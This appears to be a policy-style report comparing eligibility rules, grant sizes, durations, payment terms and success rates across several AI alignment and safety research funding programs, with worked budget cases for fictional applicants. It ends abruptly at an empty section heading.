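AISI changed its advice on project length two weeks after the launch. In the 30 July version, it recommended projects of 4 to 6 months and offered to consider longer ones case by case. On 13 August, it limited that recommendation to projects it funded directly and recommended 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. It also revised several other answers at the same time.

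| Subject | Version 1.0 (30 July 2025) | Version 2.0 (13 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 4 to 6 months; longer case by case | 4 to 6 months if AISI pays; 6 to 24 months in general |
| Start date | No answer | Soon after signing, but a later date is possible |
| Independent researchers | No answer | May apply; usually paired with a host |
| Little research experience | No answer | May apply; approval less likely |
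| Funding agreement | "Not negotiable" | "Typically not negotiable" |

The change in duration affected which budgets were practical. Suppose one researcher costs £100,000 a year, including overheads. A grant of £1 million would pay for 20 researchers for six months or five researchers for two years. Few academic groups have 20 people free to start a new project at once, so most universities had little use for the upper part of the funding range under the first version unless they needed expensive computing. An ordinary research group could spend the full amount under the second version.

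Applicants still had to guess how long a project to propose, because the recommended duration depended on who would pay, which they didn't yet know. A professor's 18-month project might have suited only AISI's own funding, while a six-month project might have been shorter than a partner would have funded. AISI assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an expert on its staff who helped improve the full proposal and could presumably advise on duration, but applicants had no such help with the first form.

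The documents were also inconsistent. In its cost guidance, AISI assumed that projects would last 4 to 6 months and ruled out long-term capital spending for that reason. In the revised clarifications, AISI reworded the ban to cover equipment mainly for use after the project ended. Anyone who read only the cost guidance would still have thought the whole fund was for short projects.

The revision appeared on the last day for submitting questions, with four weeks left to apply. People who followed the fund closely could adjust their plans, but others may have read the July version, decided six months was too short, and not checked again.

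AISI also relaxed its expectation that work begin within two weeks of signing. It now called this a preference and allowed applicants to start later, for example in March 2026, if they explained why. Teams could plan time for recruitment, and new professors who were still hiring could ask for a delay. These answers removed some of the disadvantage for people without an existing team, although short grants still make hiring difficult, as the worked cases show. The fund would pay for doctoral students while they worked on a project, but not for a full four-year doctorate.

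### Invitations to newcomers

In its application guidance, AISI welcomed researchers who were "just beginning to explore" alignment and argued that solving it would require experts who may never have considered it. But AISI also required teams to show the expertise, experience and track record needed to carry out their project. Applicants had to pass all five assessment criteria, so an original idea could not make up for a weak record.

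At the webinar, someone asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply. AISI replied that it would assess each case, but that evidence of having delivered work "in the field" was important and approval was less likely without it. It also refused to pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

Whether these statements conflict depends on what AISI meant by a newcomer. A newcomer could be an economist with thirty years of publications who knows nothing about language models, or a software engineer who has read about alignment for years but never published a paper. The economist has a long record of completing research and could apply her existing methods to a new problem. The engineer has much less to list in the form's space for five research outputs, though the form accepted products and patents as well as papers.

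The phrase "in the field" could mean alignment or the applicant's own discipline. The economist's record puts her in a strong position under the second reading, but counts for little under the first, which would make the invitation almost meaningless in practice. AISI's grant to Bergemann and Morris, who are both known for their work in economic theory, suggests the second reading. But that is a single case and they are unusually eminent, so a lecturer five years out of a doctorate in economics can't be sure of the same treatment.

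The ban on training costs probably does less harm because AISI offered successful teams an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. For an experienced mathematician, these regular conversations may be more useful than a course. They are less useful to someone who first has to learn how to design an experiment. The fund would not pay a new team's fees for a three-month introduction to machine learning before its research began.

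The rules therefore favour researchers moving into alignment from another subject over people changing careers. This is reasonable for six-month grants, since a beginner would barely have time to learn the basics. Career changers have to rely on fellowships and training programs elsewhere, or on a research group that will hire them and apply on their behalf.

### A research agenda arranged by discipline

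AISI tried to attract researchers from other disciplines mainly through the agenda itself. Most alignment agendas are organised around technical problems, so readers have to understand a problem before they can see how their skills might help. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI instead arranged its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advised readers to go straight to their own, so an information theorist could start with questions put in terms of information theory.

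AISI argued that progress would need contributions from fields ranging from cognitive science to learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data. In *notes on uk aisi alignment project*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and cited information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples.

The project by Bergemann and Morris illustrates how an outside discipline can frame a problem in a way an engineer might not. Economists who study incentives usually have to take people's memories as given. According to AISI, the two economists and their colleagues will examine "memory design", based on the fact that developers can build an AI system to remember some things and forget others. This might give developers ways to influence the system's behaviour that no employer has with a human worker.

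AISI had no preference between theoretical and empirical work. It accepted research on software and hardware security that bore on AI safety, which NSF's 2023 program would have excluded, and studies of new threats that proposed no defence. Work on governance or international relations could qualify if it fitted the research priorities, but applicants would have had to make that case within 500 words.

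The agenda gave applicants in some disciplines more guidance than those in others. AISI acknowledged that some parts were more detailed because its own staff and collaborators had worked on them, and it asked readers not to take this as a ranking. Applicants in the less detailed areas were still at a disadvantage. A researcher given only two general paragraphs has to work out alone what AISI would consider useful, which takes longer than writing a proposal from a well-defined open problem and a list of recent papers.

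The choice of advisers may also have had some influence. The seven-member board included a psychologist, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, and several computer scientists, but no economist. Two members, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, said on the project's website that they particularly valued provable guarantees of alignment. Such statements would probably encourage mathematicians more than sociologists, though they do not decide who wins.

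The funders wanted somewhat different things. In the UK government's launch announcement, Nora Ammann of ARIA expressed particular interest in mathematically rigorous assurances for AI systems. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences described two aims, speeding up the work of leading alignment researchers and attracting talented people from other fields. Both aims draw on the same budget. A funder that cares most about speeding up leading researchers' work would tend to choose established alignment groups, even when the agenda invites newcomers.

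Each funder could score full proposals by its own criteria, in addition to the shared ones. AISI did not publish those separate criteria with its guidance. A cognitive scientist's proposal could therefore match the agenda closely and pass the common assessment, yet go unfunded because no partner with money left wanted to pay for cognitive science. Having several funders could also help an unusual project, which needs only one of them to be interested, whereas at a single agency one sceptical panel can end its chances.

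It is hard to tell how well the agenda worked as a recruiting tool. The four Canadian projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics, but Brooks identifies three of the four leaders as holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so they were already established in AI research. The exception is Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, who will use simulated data from high-energy physics to study how AI systems learn.

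### The second round that did not open

AISI funded 60 of more than 800 applications in the first round. It told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in future rounds, though it would not give them individual feedback. The fund was supposed to reopen in summer 2026 but did not, despite the promise that it would, so they could not resubmit.

The people the agenda had tried to reach probably needed a second round most. An experienced alignment group could prepare a proposal within the six weeks of the first call. A psychologist who first heard of the fund in August 2025 might have needed a year to read the literature and find a collaborator in computer science, and by then there was no round to apply to.

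The cancellation also affects the winners of short grants. AISI told grant holders that they could ask for extra money but that it was not guaranteed. CIFAR said its four projects might get a second year. But a non-profit with a six-month grant from AISI has no comparable prospect, and it may lose its staff just as they have learned to work on the problem.

The Challenge Fund of March 2025 is one possible model for the "academic" programs that AISI still expects to run. AISI offered academic institutions and non-profits worldwide £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and the fund's invitation did not mention companies. If the next program follows that model, small non-profits could still apply, but start-ups would lose the access they had in the Alignment Project. The largest grants would be a fifth the size of the Alignment Project's largest.

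## Rule texts: industry pools and national schemes

The Alignment Project accepts companies, universities and non-profits from any country, but it pays researchers only through a host. The programs in the table below have different rules. Two are not jointly funded in the strict sense, because the Canadian government alone funds the Catalyst Projects and Schmidt Sciences alone funds Science of Trustworthy AI. The Schmidt call is a useful comparison because no government agency helped set its rules.

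| Program | Who can lead | Where | People without a host | Grant size | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023–2024) | Academic labs, non-profits, individuals | Most countries | Yes | $100,000 to $2 million; $150,000 for graduate students | 2 years; 1 year for students |
| AI Safety Fund (2024 calls) | Academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers, some companies | Worldwide, except sanctioned countries | Unclear | $350,000 to $600,000; up to $500,000 for work on AI agents | 1 year |
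| Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | Universities, businesses, civil society, public bodies | UK | No | Up to £200,000 | 1 year |
| Canadian Catalyst Projects (October 2025 call) | University faculty in the social sciences and humanities | Canada | No | Up to C$70,000 a year | 2 years |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (2026) | Universities and non-profits | Worldwide, except sanctioned countries | No | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | 3 years |

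### Two pools with company money

In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI announced a $10 million program for outside research. It described the program as a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how they divided the cost. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* put the share of Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, at half or more, but gave no evidence.

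Individual researchers could apply directly for as much money as a laboratory could, for one or two years, according to Grantable's listing *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could apply directly for a one-year fellowship that paid a $75,000 stipend and another $75,000 for computing and research. OpenAI told applicants it generally hoped to pay the computing money to the students themselves, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, most doctoral students can't lead a project.

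OpenAI required no earlier work on alignment and promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline. It asked winners for a short email every quarter and expected them to publish their results. But the topics favoured people who already worked in machine learning. They included interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor). A philosopher would probably have needed a technical collaborator, or a good argument for a topic outside OpenAI's list.

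OpenAI hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. By February 2026 it was supporting outside researchers through the Alignment Project, with Renaissance Philanthropy administering its contribution, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). That money reaches researchers through hosts, so it does not replace the earlier program's support for individuals.

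The AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI also pays into, describes its applicants in similar words but may mean something different by them. Its request for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), invited academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities", but did not define "mission-driven". A start-up founded to make AI safer would presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether an ordinary security consultancy would. Companies had a real chance of funding, since the British firm Faculty AI is among the fund's grantees.

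"Independent" is harder to interpret. In its copy of the fund's biosecurity call, fundsforNGOs, a website that reposts funding opportunities, says the grants are for independent researchers *affiliated with* universities, research institutions, non-profits and social enterprises anywhere in the world. On that reading, the fund wanted researchers who were independent of the AI companies but still affiliated with an institution. Researchers without an affiliation would have been wise to ask whether they were eligible before writing a proposal.

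The fund planned to give $350,000 to $600,000 to each cybersecurity or biosecurity project and to fund eight to ten projects at first. A month later, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents set a cap of $500,000 and no minimum. All projects had to finish within a year. One researcher would struggle to spend $350,000 in that time without large computing costs, so the range suited small teams. The cybersecurity call made only the upper limit a formal condition, so a smaller request may have been acceptable, but an applicant who looked only at the range would not have known that.

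All projects had to concern frontier models and their deployed versions, which ruled out most pure theory. Psychologists had more opportunities, because the fund asked for tests of phishing and other manipulation designed with experts in behavioural science, and for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. The call on agents also covered scalable oversight, a standard alignment topic about how people can supervise AI systems as those systems become more autonomous.

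Reviewers considered each team's degrees, publications and earlier projects, but the fund was open to people without a track record if their project was well scoped and promising. It suggested that they name experienced advisers. This is more practical advice than AISI gave career changers in the Alignment Project, although a newcomer still has to know someone willing to advise.

### The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants

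For these grants the host had to be in the UK. In AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, required applicants to be "associated with" a host, which could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or part of government. The condition was stricter by the time applications opened in October, when AISI told people with no organisation that they had to be employed by a host, in a question-and-answer document, AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024).

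Foreign researchers could be international co-leads if a research organisation abroad employed them and they made a major intellectual contribution. Foreign partners could receive up to 30% of a grant, or £60,000 if the grant was the maximum £200,000. The British host received all the money, passed on the foreign share and had to check the partner's eligibility itself. If the British lead left, the foreign co-lead could not take over, even if most of the ideas were theirs.

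Start-ups may have found it harder than universities to include a foreign co-lead. The policy on international co-leads excluded Innovate UK, the partner agency that supports businesses, and AISI did not explain how this affected companies applying under that agency's rules. Subcontracting was not an obvious alternative, because AISI described subcontractors as coming from "anywhere in the UK".

The two official texts also conflicted on how many applications an organisation could make. AISI's questions and answers set no limit for host organisations and allowed each person to lead one application and co-lead another. The government's notice, AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, allowed applicants to submit only one bid "as the lead organisation". A university that read only the notice might have held an unnecessary internal competition to choose its bid.

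AISI invited researchers "in every field and at every career stage" and hoped to find groups it knew little about. The program covered how AI might harm the economy, infrastructure and sectors such as law, health and education over the next two to five years. Lawyers and sociologists could therefore apply with questions from their own disciplines, which NSF's 2023 call made difficult. But research on how models acquire unintended goals was probably out of scope, since AISI distinguished the program from research on making the models themselves safer.

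AISI warned that it might use partial randomisation, in effect a lottery among some of the applications, when it drew up the shortlist. This could have reduced the advantage of a famous name. If AISI held such a lottery and kept records, the applicants in it would make a good natural experiment, because only chance would separate those shortlisted from the rest.

Successful teams had to be ready to start on 5 February 2025, about three weeks after the final decisions. The first grants were for exploratory work, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a second phase. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the budget would grow from £4 million to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed. AISI does not mention another phase on its current grants page.

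### The Canadian program

CIFAR runs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute has a federal budget of $27 million, according to Lowey (2025) in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The program's directors told Lowey they would initially focus on known and emerging risks, not on the possibility that a much more intelligent AI threatens human survival. Alignment is still one of the institute's priority areas.

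Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that the first Catalyst Grants paid $100,000 for one year and supported up to two postdocs per project. The second call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (CIFAR, 2025), allowed one or two leads per project, each with a faculty post at a Canadian university. The main lead had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities, and a computer scientist, who would usually lead, could only be the second lead or a collaborator. CIFAR offered to introduce researchers from different disciplines to each other.

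The scoring also helped newcomers, because applicants' past research counted for 15% of the score and the project's potential benefit to society for 35%. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, a weak record alone was enough to fail an application.

The grants were small, at C$70,000 a year, which pays for roughly one postdoc. CIFAR covered only direct costs, so the university had to absorb its overheads. At most 20% of a project's costs, or C$14,000 a year, could go on computing, which is enough to test existing models but not to train large ones. Non-profit laboratories, companies and postdocs without a faculty affiliation could not lead projects.

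CIFAR also funds larger teams, called Solution Networks, with $700,000 each, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Each team has up to six members. At least one must be from Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute, Canada's three national AI institutes, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*. One stream required most of the team to be in Canada, and another required a member in the Global South. CIFAR excluded projects that were purely technical or mainly aimed to advance a field of study, so the program offered little to alignment theorists.

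The theorist's better chance was the Alignment Project, where applicants for CIFAR's Canadian money did not have to come from the social sciences. Brooks also reported grants of up to $165,000 a year, which is more than twice the annual amount in the second Catalyst call if both figures are in Canadian dollars. It is unclear whether CIFAR would have funded a Canadian company or non-profit from its share, because both were eligible under AISI's rules but not under CIFAR's own Catalyst rules.

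### Schmidt Sciences as a single funder

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers much larger grants. Its 2026 call had one tier for projects up to $1 million and another for projects from $1 million to over $5 million, with projects in both tiers lasting one to three years. Unlike NSF, it let applicants submit several proposals. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger projects. It gave priority in the larger tier to work that was a primary focus for the lead applicant, and it preferred collaborations between several laboratories.

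It also let organisations apply before they had 501(c)(3) status, the main US tax category for charities, or a foreign equivalent. A host needed the status only by the final stage of selection, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Founders of a new non-profit could therefore find out whether their idea was competitive before finishing the paperwork, whereas in the Alignment Project they needed a registration number to fill in the form.

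Companies could join a project but not lead one. Overheads could be at most 10% of the total award, so a $1 million grant would provide $900,000 for research and $100,000 for the host's overheads. If a university's actual overheads were 40% of direct costs, or $360,000, it would have to cover the other $260,000 itself. A non-profit with low office costs could stay within the limit much more easily.

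Schmidt Sciences usually pays out three-year funding in one-year gifts and decides on each renewal after seeing a progress report. Without a guarantee of the later years, a university may not be able to offer a postdoc a three-year contract. Schmidt Sciences was willing to pay several years in advance for such posts, but only if the university showed that it was legally required to have the money first.

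Some of these conditions carried over into joint funding in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the 2026 call with five funders. Schmidt Sciences managed the call, and companies again could not lead. Independent researchers could apply, but they had to join an eligible non-profit or find a fiscal sponsor (a charity that manages a grant for someone else) before receiving money. The 10% limit on overheads applied only if Schmidt Sciences funded the project, so hosts had to apply for up to $1 million without knowing how much of their overheads the grant could cover.

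### Why the rules differ

Funders explain some of these rules themselves. Other explanations are inferences from the law or from comparing programs, and the table lists the two separately.

| Rule | What the funder states | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| UK host for Systemic AI Safety Grants | The grants should strengthen the UK's role in AI safety | The rule came from the public funders that ran the program |
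| Subsidy test for non-academic hosts | They must be eligible for UK subsidies | None needed |
| Canadian faculty as leads | The program should build a research community across Canada | Universities are easier to hold to account for public money |
| Charitable host for Schmidt Sciences | US law on charitable funding | None needed |
| No companies as leads for Schmidt Sciences | Academic and non-profit work lacks commercial funding | Grants to companies need more legal oversight |
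| No awards to sanctioned countries | US sanctions | None needed |
| Plan for sensitive findings in the AI Safety Fund | Some results could cause harm if published | Donor companies worry about liability and attacks on their models |
| Direct payments by OpenAI to students | Students should control their own research money | A company faces fewer restrictions than a foundation |

The UK rule more likely stems from how the grants were paid than from public accountability. UK Research and Innovation made the payments under its standard terms, which are designed mainly for British organisations. A government spending taxpayers' money does have a reason to prefer domestic hosts, and Canada's federal record of its payments to CIFAR, Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, mentions developing and retaining skilled people. But in March 2025, months after closing the Systemic AI Safety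 Grants, AISI opened its Challenge Fund to foreign universities and non-profits, so it could evidently pay them under UK law.

Accountability may have a stronger effect on when the money arrives. In its notice for the later fund, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, the government promised payment at the end of a project, once AISI had approved a final report, with earlier instalments only in some cases. On its own website, AISI promised monthly payments instead. Under either schedule, the government avoids paying for work that isn't done.

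Under US tax law, a private foundation can generally fund a foreign organisation either by establishing that the organisation is equivalent to a US public charity or by taking formal responsibility for checking and reporting how the money is spent. Schmidt Sciences relies on equivalency and uses a service called NGOsource to assess it. The check can take 90 days, and Schmidt Sciences pays for it but does not accept one done by another provider. A university in Nairobi might have to supply its governing documents and accounts before receiving its first payment, while a US university would already have the right status.

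Tax rules can also restrict how hosts spend the money. A foreign host may have US tax withheld if it spends the grant on activities in the United States, so Schmidt Sciences advises these hosts to pay for American conferences from other sources or ask about alternatives. A large university can do this at little cost, but it is harder for a new group abroad that has no other travel budget and wants to meet the researchers who dominate the field.

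A US private foundation that makes research grants to individuals normally needs the Internal Revenue Service to approve its selection procedure in advance. Schmidt Sciences does not cite this requirement, but the requirement would help explain why the 2026 joint call directed independent researchers to a fiscal sponsor. Eric Schmidt also backed OpenAI's program, which offered money to individuals, so the difference probably depends more on who administered the grants than on what the donor wanted.

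The ban on companies as leads is more of a choice. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies have weak incentives to fund basic safety research whose benefits are widely shared, so philanthropy should support academics and non-profits. US law lets foundations fund a company's work for a charitable purpose, with extra oversight. The AI Safety Fund, which Schmidt Sciences helped pay for, accepted mission-driven companies.

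The AI Safety Fund's conditions are harder to explain because its donors make the models that grantees study. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, confirm in advance that they could sign a template agreement, and have a procedure for handling security-sensitive discoveries. The fund stated that it was independent of its donors and that criticizing them would not disqualify an applicant. It did not mention the companies' legal exposure, but a study showing that a particular model can break into software could harm the reputation of the company that made it and help attackers. The template agreement may matter most to state universities, whose lawyers often have to change standard terms and would have had to review these before knowing whether the project would be funded.

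## Worked cases: six applicants and three budgets

Whether someone can get one of these grants usually depends on several rules at once. The table below applies those rules to six fictional applicants and gives the role each could have had in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. The calls have closed, so the answers are deductions from the published rules of past rounds. No funder has ruled on these cases. A "partner" here means anyone who joins a project that someone else leads, for example as a consultant or through a subaward.

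| Applicant | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured economist at a US university | May lead | May lead | May lead |
| Employee of a London research charity | Partner only | May lead | May lead |
| Lecturer in Nairobi | Partner only | May lead | May lead |
| Independent engineer in São Paulo | Partner only | May lead if paired with a host; otherwise partner only | Unclear whether he may lead; may be a partner |
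| UK doctoral student on a stipend | Partner only | Partner only | Unclear whether he may lead; may be a partner |
| Founder of a US start-up | Partner only | May lead, perhaps with investment instead of a grant | May lead if the company is "mission-driven" |

No cell says "barred", because each program lets outsiders join someone else's team if they are invited.

The economist can lead a project in any of the three programs, but she would have to adapt her research for two of them. A purely theoretical project could not meet NSF's validation requirement. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) limits its grants to technical research on frontier models. She would probably need a computer scientist who could run experiments.

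### Partners outside the United States

In the NSF column, four of the five partners are abroad, and a US host must justify paying them. In the version of the rule reproduced by GrantExec, a website that lists funding opportunities, the host must explain why the partner's own country can't support the work. This is probably easier to argue for the lecturer in Nairobi than for the charity in London, since Britain has large research funders.

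The justification also leaves less room for the research, because it goes in the 15-page project description, according to a checklist from Georgia Tech (2023). The applicant must also tick a box on the cover sheet. An unpaid role would presumably avoid the problem, but then the lecturer's own university would have to give her time for the work.

The start-up founder can't lead either, but she is in the United States, so a university could pay her company through a subaward without raising any issue of foreign funding. That makes her a more convenient partner on an NSF grant than a British researcher with a stronger record.

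### Contracts and signatures

The Alignment Project requires applicants to be employed for the whole grant. The charity employee meets this requirement if her job is permanent, but the lecturer may not meet it for a two-year project if her university renews her contract every year.

The doctoral student can't lead because a stipend isn't a salary. He might be able to if he also teaches, because AISI did not specify what job the contract had to cover. A part-time teaching contract that ran for the whole project would satisfy the literal text. But universities often hire students to teach for one term at a time, and he would still need the university's authority to apply. It would be simpler for his supervisor to lead and pay him from the grant.

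The founder could fail the same test, because someone who lives on savings while building a company may never have signed an employment contract with it. She can fix this by having the company employ her, but the company may then have to pay her a salary before any grant money arrives.

The AI Safety Fund's calls contain no rule about employment. Applicants had to confirm that they could sign the grant agreement, which a student normally can't do on a university's behalf. So either the university signs, or the student applies as an individual and is in the same position as the engineer in São Paulo.

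### The engineer without a host

The engineer's chances at the AI Safety Fund depend on whether "independent" researchers needed an affiliation, which the fund's texts left unclear. All eleven grantees named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are organisations, but that doesn't prove individuals were ineligible.

He could have asked the fund about his eligibility, but only early on. According to the AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024), the biosecurity call opened on 18 November 2024, and the fund took questions for one week. Proposals were due two months after the opening, so anyone who found the call in December could still apply but could no longer ask questions. Applying might still have been worthwhile, because the fund offered to share strong proposals with other philanthropists if the applicant agreed, and one of them might have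 been able to pay an individual.

He could apply to the Alignment Project alone and hope that AISI would find him a host. He could also register a company at his own expense, but the company might then be offered investment instead of the grant he wanted.

His safest route is probably through the charity in London. In its cost guidance, the UK AI Security Institute counts contractors who work directly on a project as personnel costs, so the charity could pay him for six months without employing him or moving him to Britain. He would do the research, but the charity would have the relationship with the funder, and he would have no grant in his own name to mention in his next application.

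### What three grants buy

The next calculation is how much research a successful applicant could do with each of three grants. The first is $800,000 over three years, the largest Foundation project in NSF's program. The other two, £450,000 over twelve months and £100,000 over six months, are sizes that the Alignment Project allowed.

The unit is the person-month, one person's full-time work for one month. The number of person-months a grant can buy is its amount divided by the monthly cost of a researcher, including overheads.

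The cost estimate for the British grants starts from an official pay rate. Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations* lets very small businesses without a payroll charge their own labour at £22 an hour for up to 40 hours a week, or £45,760 over 52 weeks. Adding about 30% for an employee's pension and the employer's taxes brings this to roughly £60,000 a year, or £5,000 a month. AISI's simplest overhead option adds 20% of labour costs, making the total £6,000 a month.

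The American figures are rougher. OpenAI's 2023 program for graduate students paid a stipend of $75,000. Adding a third for benefits gives $100,000 a year, which is generous for a doctoral student but reasonable for a postdoc. Adding university overheads, assumed to be 50% of direct costs, brings the total to $12,500 a month. Actual overhead rates differ between universities.

The calculation assumes that recruitment takes four months, with one month to advertise and choose someone and three for that person to work out their notice. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that hiring takes time but gave no typical figure. The calculation also assumes that all the money is spent on people, so the results are upper limits for any project that also has to buy computing or travel.

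| Grant | Money per year | Full-time posts | Person-months with staff in place | Person-months if every post is empty for four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 over 36 months | $267,000 | 1.8 | 64 | 57 |
| £450,000 over 12 months | £450,000 | 6.3 | 75 | 50 |
| £100,000 over 6 months | £200,000 (annual rate) | 2.8 | 17 | 6 |

A team that has to recruit loses 11% of its person-months on the three-year grant, a third on the one-year grant and two thirds on the six-month grant. On the six-month grant, each new researcher works for only two months before the money ends. Few people would leave a job for that, and two months is barely enough to learn the team's code.

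The host could not keep the money it saved on salaries, because AISI pays costs after the host has incurred them. With 2.8 posts filled for only two months, the host could claim about £33,000 of its £100,000. To spend the full amount, it would have to employ eight researchers for those two months.

### Changing the assumptions

Overheads are the easiest assumption to test because the funders' rules differ. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) limits overheads to 10% of the total award. Applying that limit to the three grants gives the following results.

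| Grant | Person-months with staff in place | Person-months if every post is empty for four months | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 over 36 months | 86 | 77 | 11% |
| £450,000 over 12 months | 81 | 54 | 33% |
| £100,000 over 6 months | 18 | 6 | 67% |

The American grant now buys about a third more research, although the university has to cover the overheads the funder won't pay. The share lost to recruitment doesn't change, because it is the length of the delay divided by the length of the grant. Salaries don't affect it either. If a researcher in Nairobi costs half as much as one in London, £100,000 buys 33 person-months there, but a team that has to hire still loses two thirds of them.

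The result depends on how long the host takes to recruit. With a six-month grant, a host that recruits in two months has four months left for the work, and one that takes six months has none.

The loss also depends on when the grant period begins. The UK AI Security Institute let teams ask for a later start, such as March 2026, and would not reject a strong proposal only because the team had to recruit. Its decisions were due by 19 November 2025. A host that started recruiting that day would have its researcher in place around 19 March, so with a March start the team could work for nearly the full six months. The applicants who lose time are therefore mainly those who don't ask for a delay or whose funder refuses one.

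### How much cash the host needs

If a grant is paid monthly in arrears and each payment takes another month to process, the host has spent two months' money before the first payment arrives. Each later payment covers one month's costs as another month's fall due, so the host remains up to two months out of pocket until the project ends.

The table shows the most that a host would have to cover at any point, assuming it spends the grant evenly.

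| Payment terms | £450,000 over 12 months | £100,000 over 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, one month to process | £75,000 | £33,000 |
| Monthly, two months to process | £112,500 | £50,000 |
| Quarterly, one month to process | £150,000 | £67,000 |
| One payment at the end | £450,000 | £100,000 |

Monthly payment is fairly generous by comparison. UKRI's *Supplementary HE Guarantee Cost Eligibility Guidance* (2025), which covers British grants that replace European Union research funding, refers to payment quarterly in arrears. Those terms would double the cash a host needs.

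A charity without £75,000 in the bank might borrow it. At 8% interest, the loan would cost £6,000 a year. AISI's cost guidance has no category that would cover the interest, so the charity would have to pay it from other income.

AISI's offer to consider one advance payment may help less than it seems to. Suppose the advance covers the first month of the £450,000 project and AISI pays for every later month in arrears. The payment for the second month arrives at the end of the third, when the host has spent £112,500 and received only the £37,500 advance. That £75,000 shortfall is the same as it would be without the advance, but comes a month later. An advance solves the problem only if the host can keep it as working capital and settle it against the last payments.

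### Who can use each grant

The three-year grant suits people who supervise doctoral students. It pays for nearly two posts. If the economist wins this grant, she can spend the first four months recruiting and still have 32 months left. She could hire a student who has never worked on alignment, which would be pointless with a six-month grant.

The £450,000 grant best suits an organisation that already employs about six researchers and can move them to a new project. The London charity might be one, if it has the cash. A university department would find it harder because its permanent staff have to teach, and a new postdoc could expect a contract of only eight months after the recruitment period.

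However, an existing team may do alignment research even without the grant. If the charity uses the grant to pay six people who would otherwise have worked on a similar project with a donor's money, the field gains much less than 75 person-months. If the charity moves them from another subject, the field gains their work, but they will need part of the year to learn the new subject.

The £100,000 grant works best for people who don't need to hire anyone. The economist could spend it on her own time, since AISI's cost guidance includes investigators' salaries. If her time costs £10,000 a month before overheads, six months of full-time research would cost £72,000 including overheads. The remaining £28,000 would pay a contractor like the engineer for more than four months at the rate assumed above. This is a good way for a theorist to try out a new subject if her university will release her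 from teaching.

The doctoral student would benefit least from a short grant of his own, even if the rules let him lead one. He already has an income and can't finish a degree in six months. He would gain more from a supervisor with a three-year grant.

If the founder's company has little cash but has a product that could attract investors, investment may be more practical than a grant. Investors usually pay when the deal closes, so the company would have the money before it hired anyone.

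## Records of who applied and who was funded

The Alignment Project funded about one in thirteen applications. Its results are the best guide to who gets alignment money when the rules bar few organisations. NSF and the AI Safety Fund have each announced a group of eleven projects, chosen under narrower rules about host institutions or research topics.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI judged every short form for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those teams with their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and funded 60.

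| Stage | Applications | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Over 800 | | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | 7.5% |

The percentages assume exactly 800 applications, so the true shares of all applications are slightly lower.

About 700 of the 740 rejections came at the first stage, when AISI had read only the short first form. People from other disciplines therefore had little space to explain why their work was relevant. AISI gave no separate count of ineligible applicants. The number was probably small because the rules were broad, but it could include many of the people without a host.

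Shortlisted teams had a better than even chance of being funded, and at that stage the outcome depended a good deal on the size of the budget. OpenAI said its contribution increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. If the average project cost £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 of the 60 funded projects. Without that money, the overall success rate would have been about 6% under the same eligibility rules. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly another £18 million.

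### What the winners received

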